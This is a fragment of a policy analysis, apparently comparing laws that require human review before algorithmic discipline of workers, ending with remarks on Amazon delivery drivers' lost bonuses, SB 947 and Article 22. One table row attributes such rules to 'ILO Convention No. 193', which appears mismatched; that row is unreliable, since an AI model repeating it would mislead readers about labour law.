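| EU AI Act | General oversight, but no check of each alert | No review required |
| UK, 2025 Act | No, for most decisions | Yes, on request |
| Australian deactivation code | Yes, normally, for deactivation | Yes, through the Fair Work Commission |
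| ILO Convention No. 193 | No | Yes, on request |

The laws that require human review before discipline mostly protect a driver's job or account. The penalty Amazon drivers complain about most is a lost bonus. The best arguments for requiring review before that penalty rest on SB 947 and Article 22, and both depend on how a court classifies the bonus. Neither law covers a DSP driver in Texas or Ohio.
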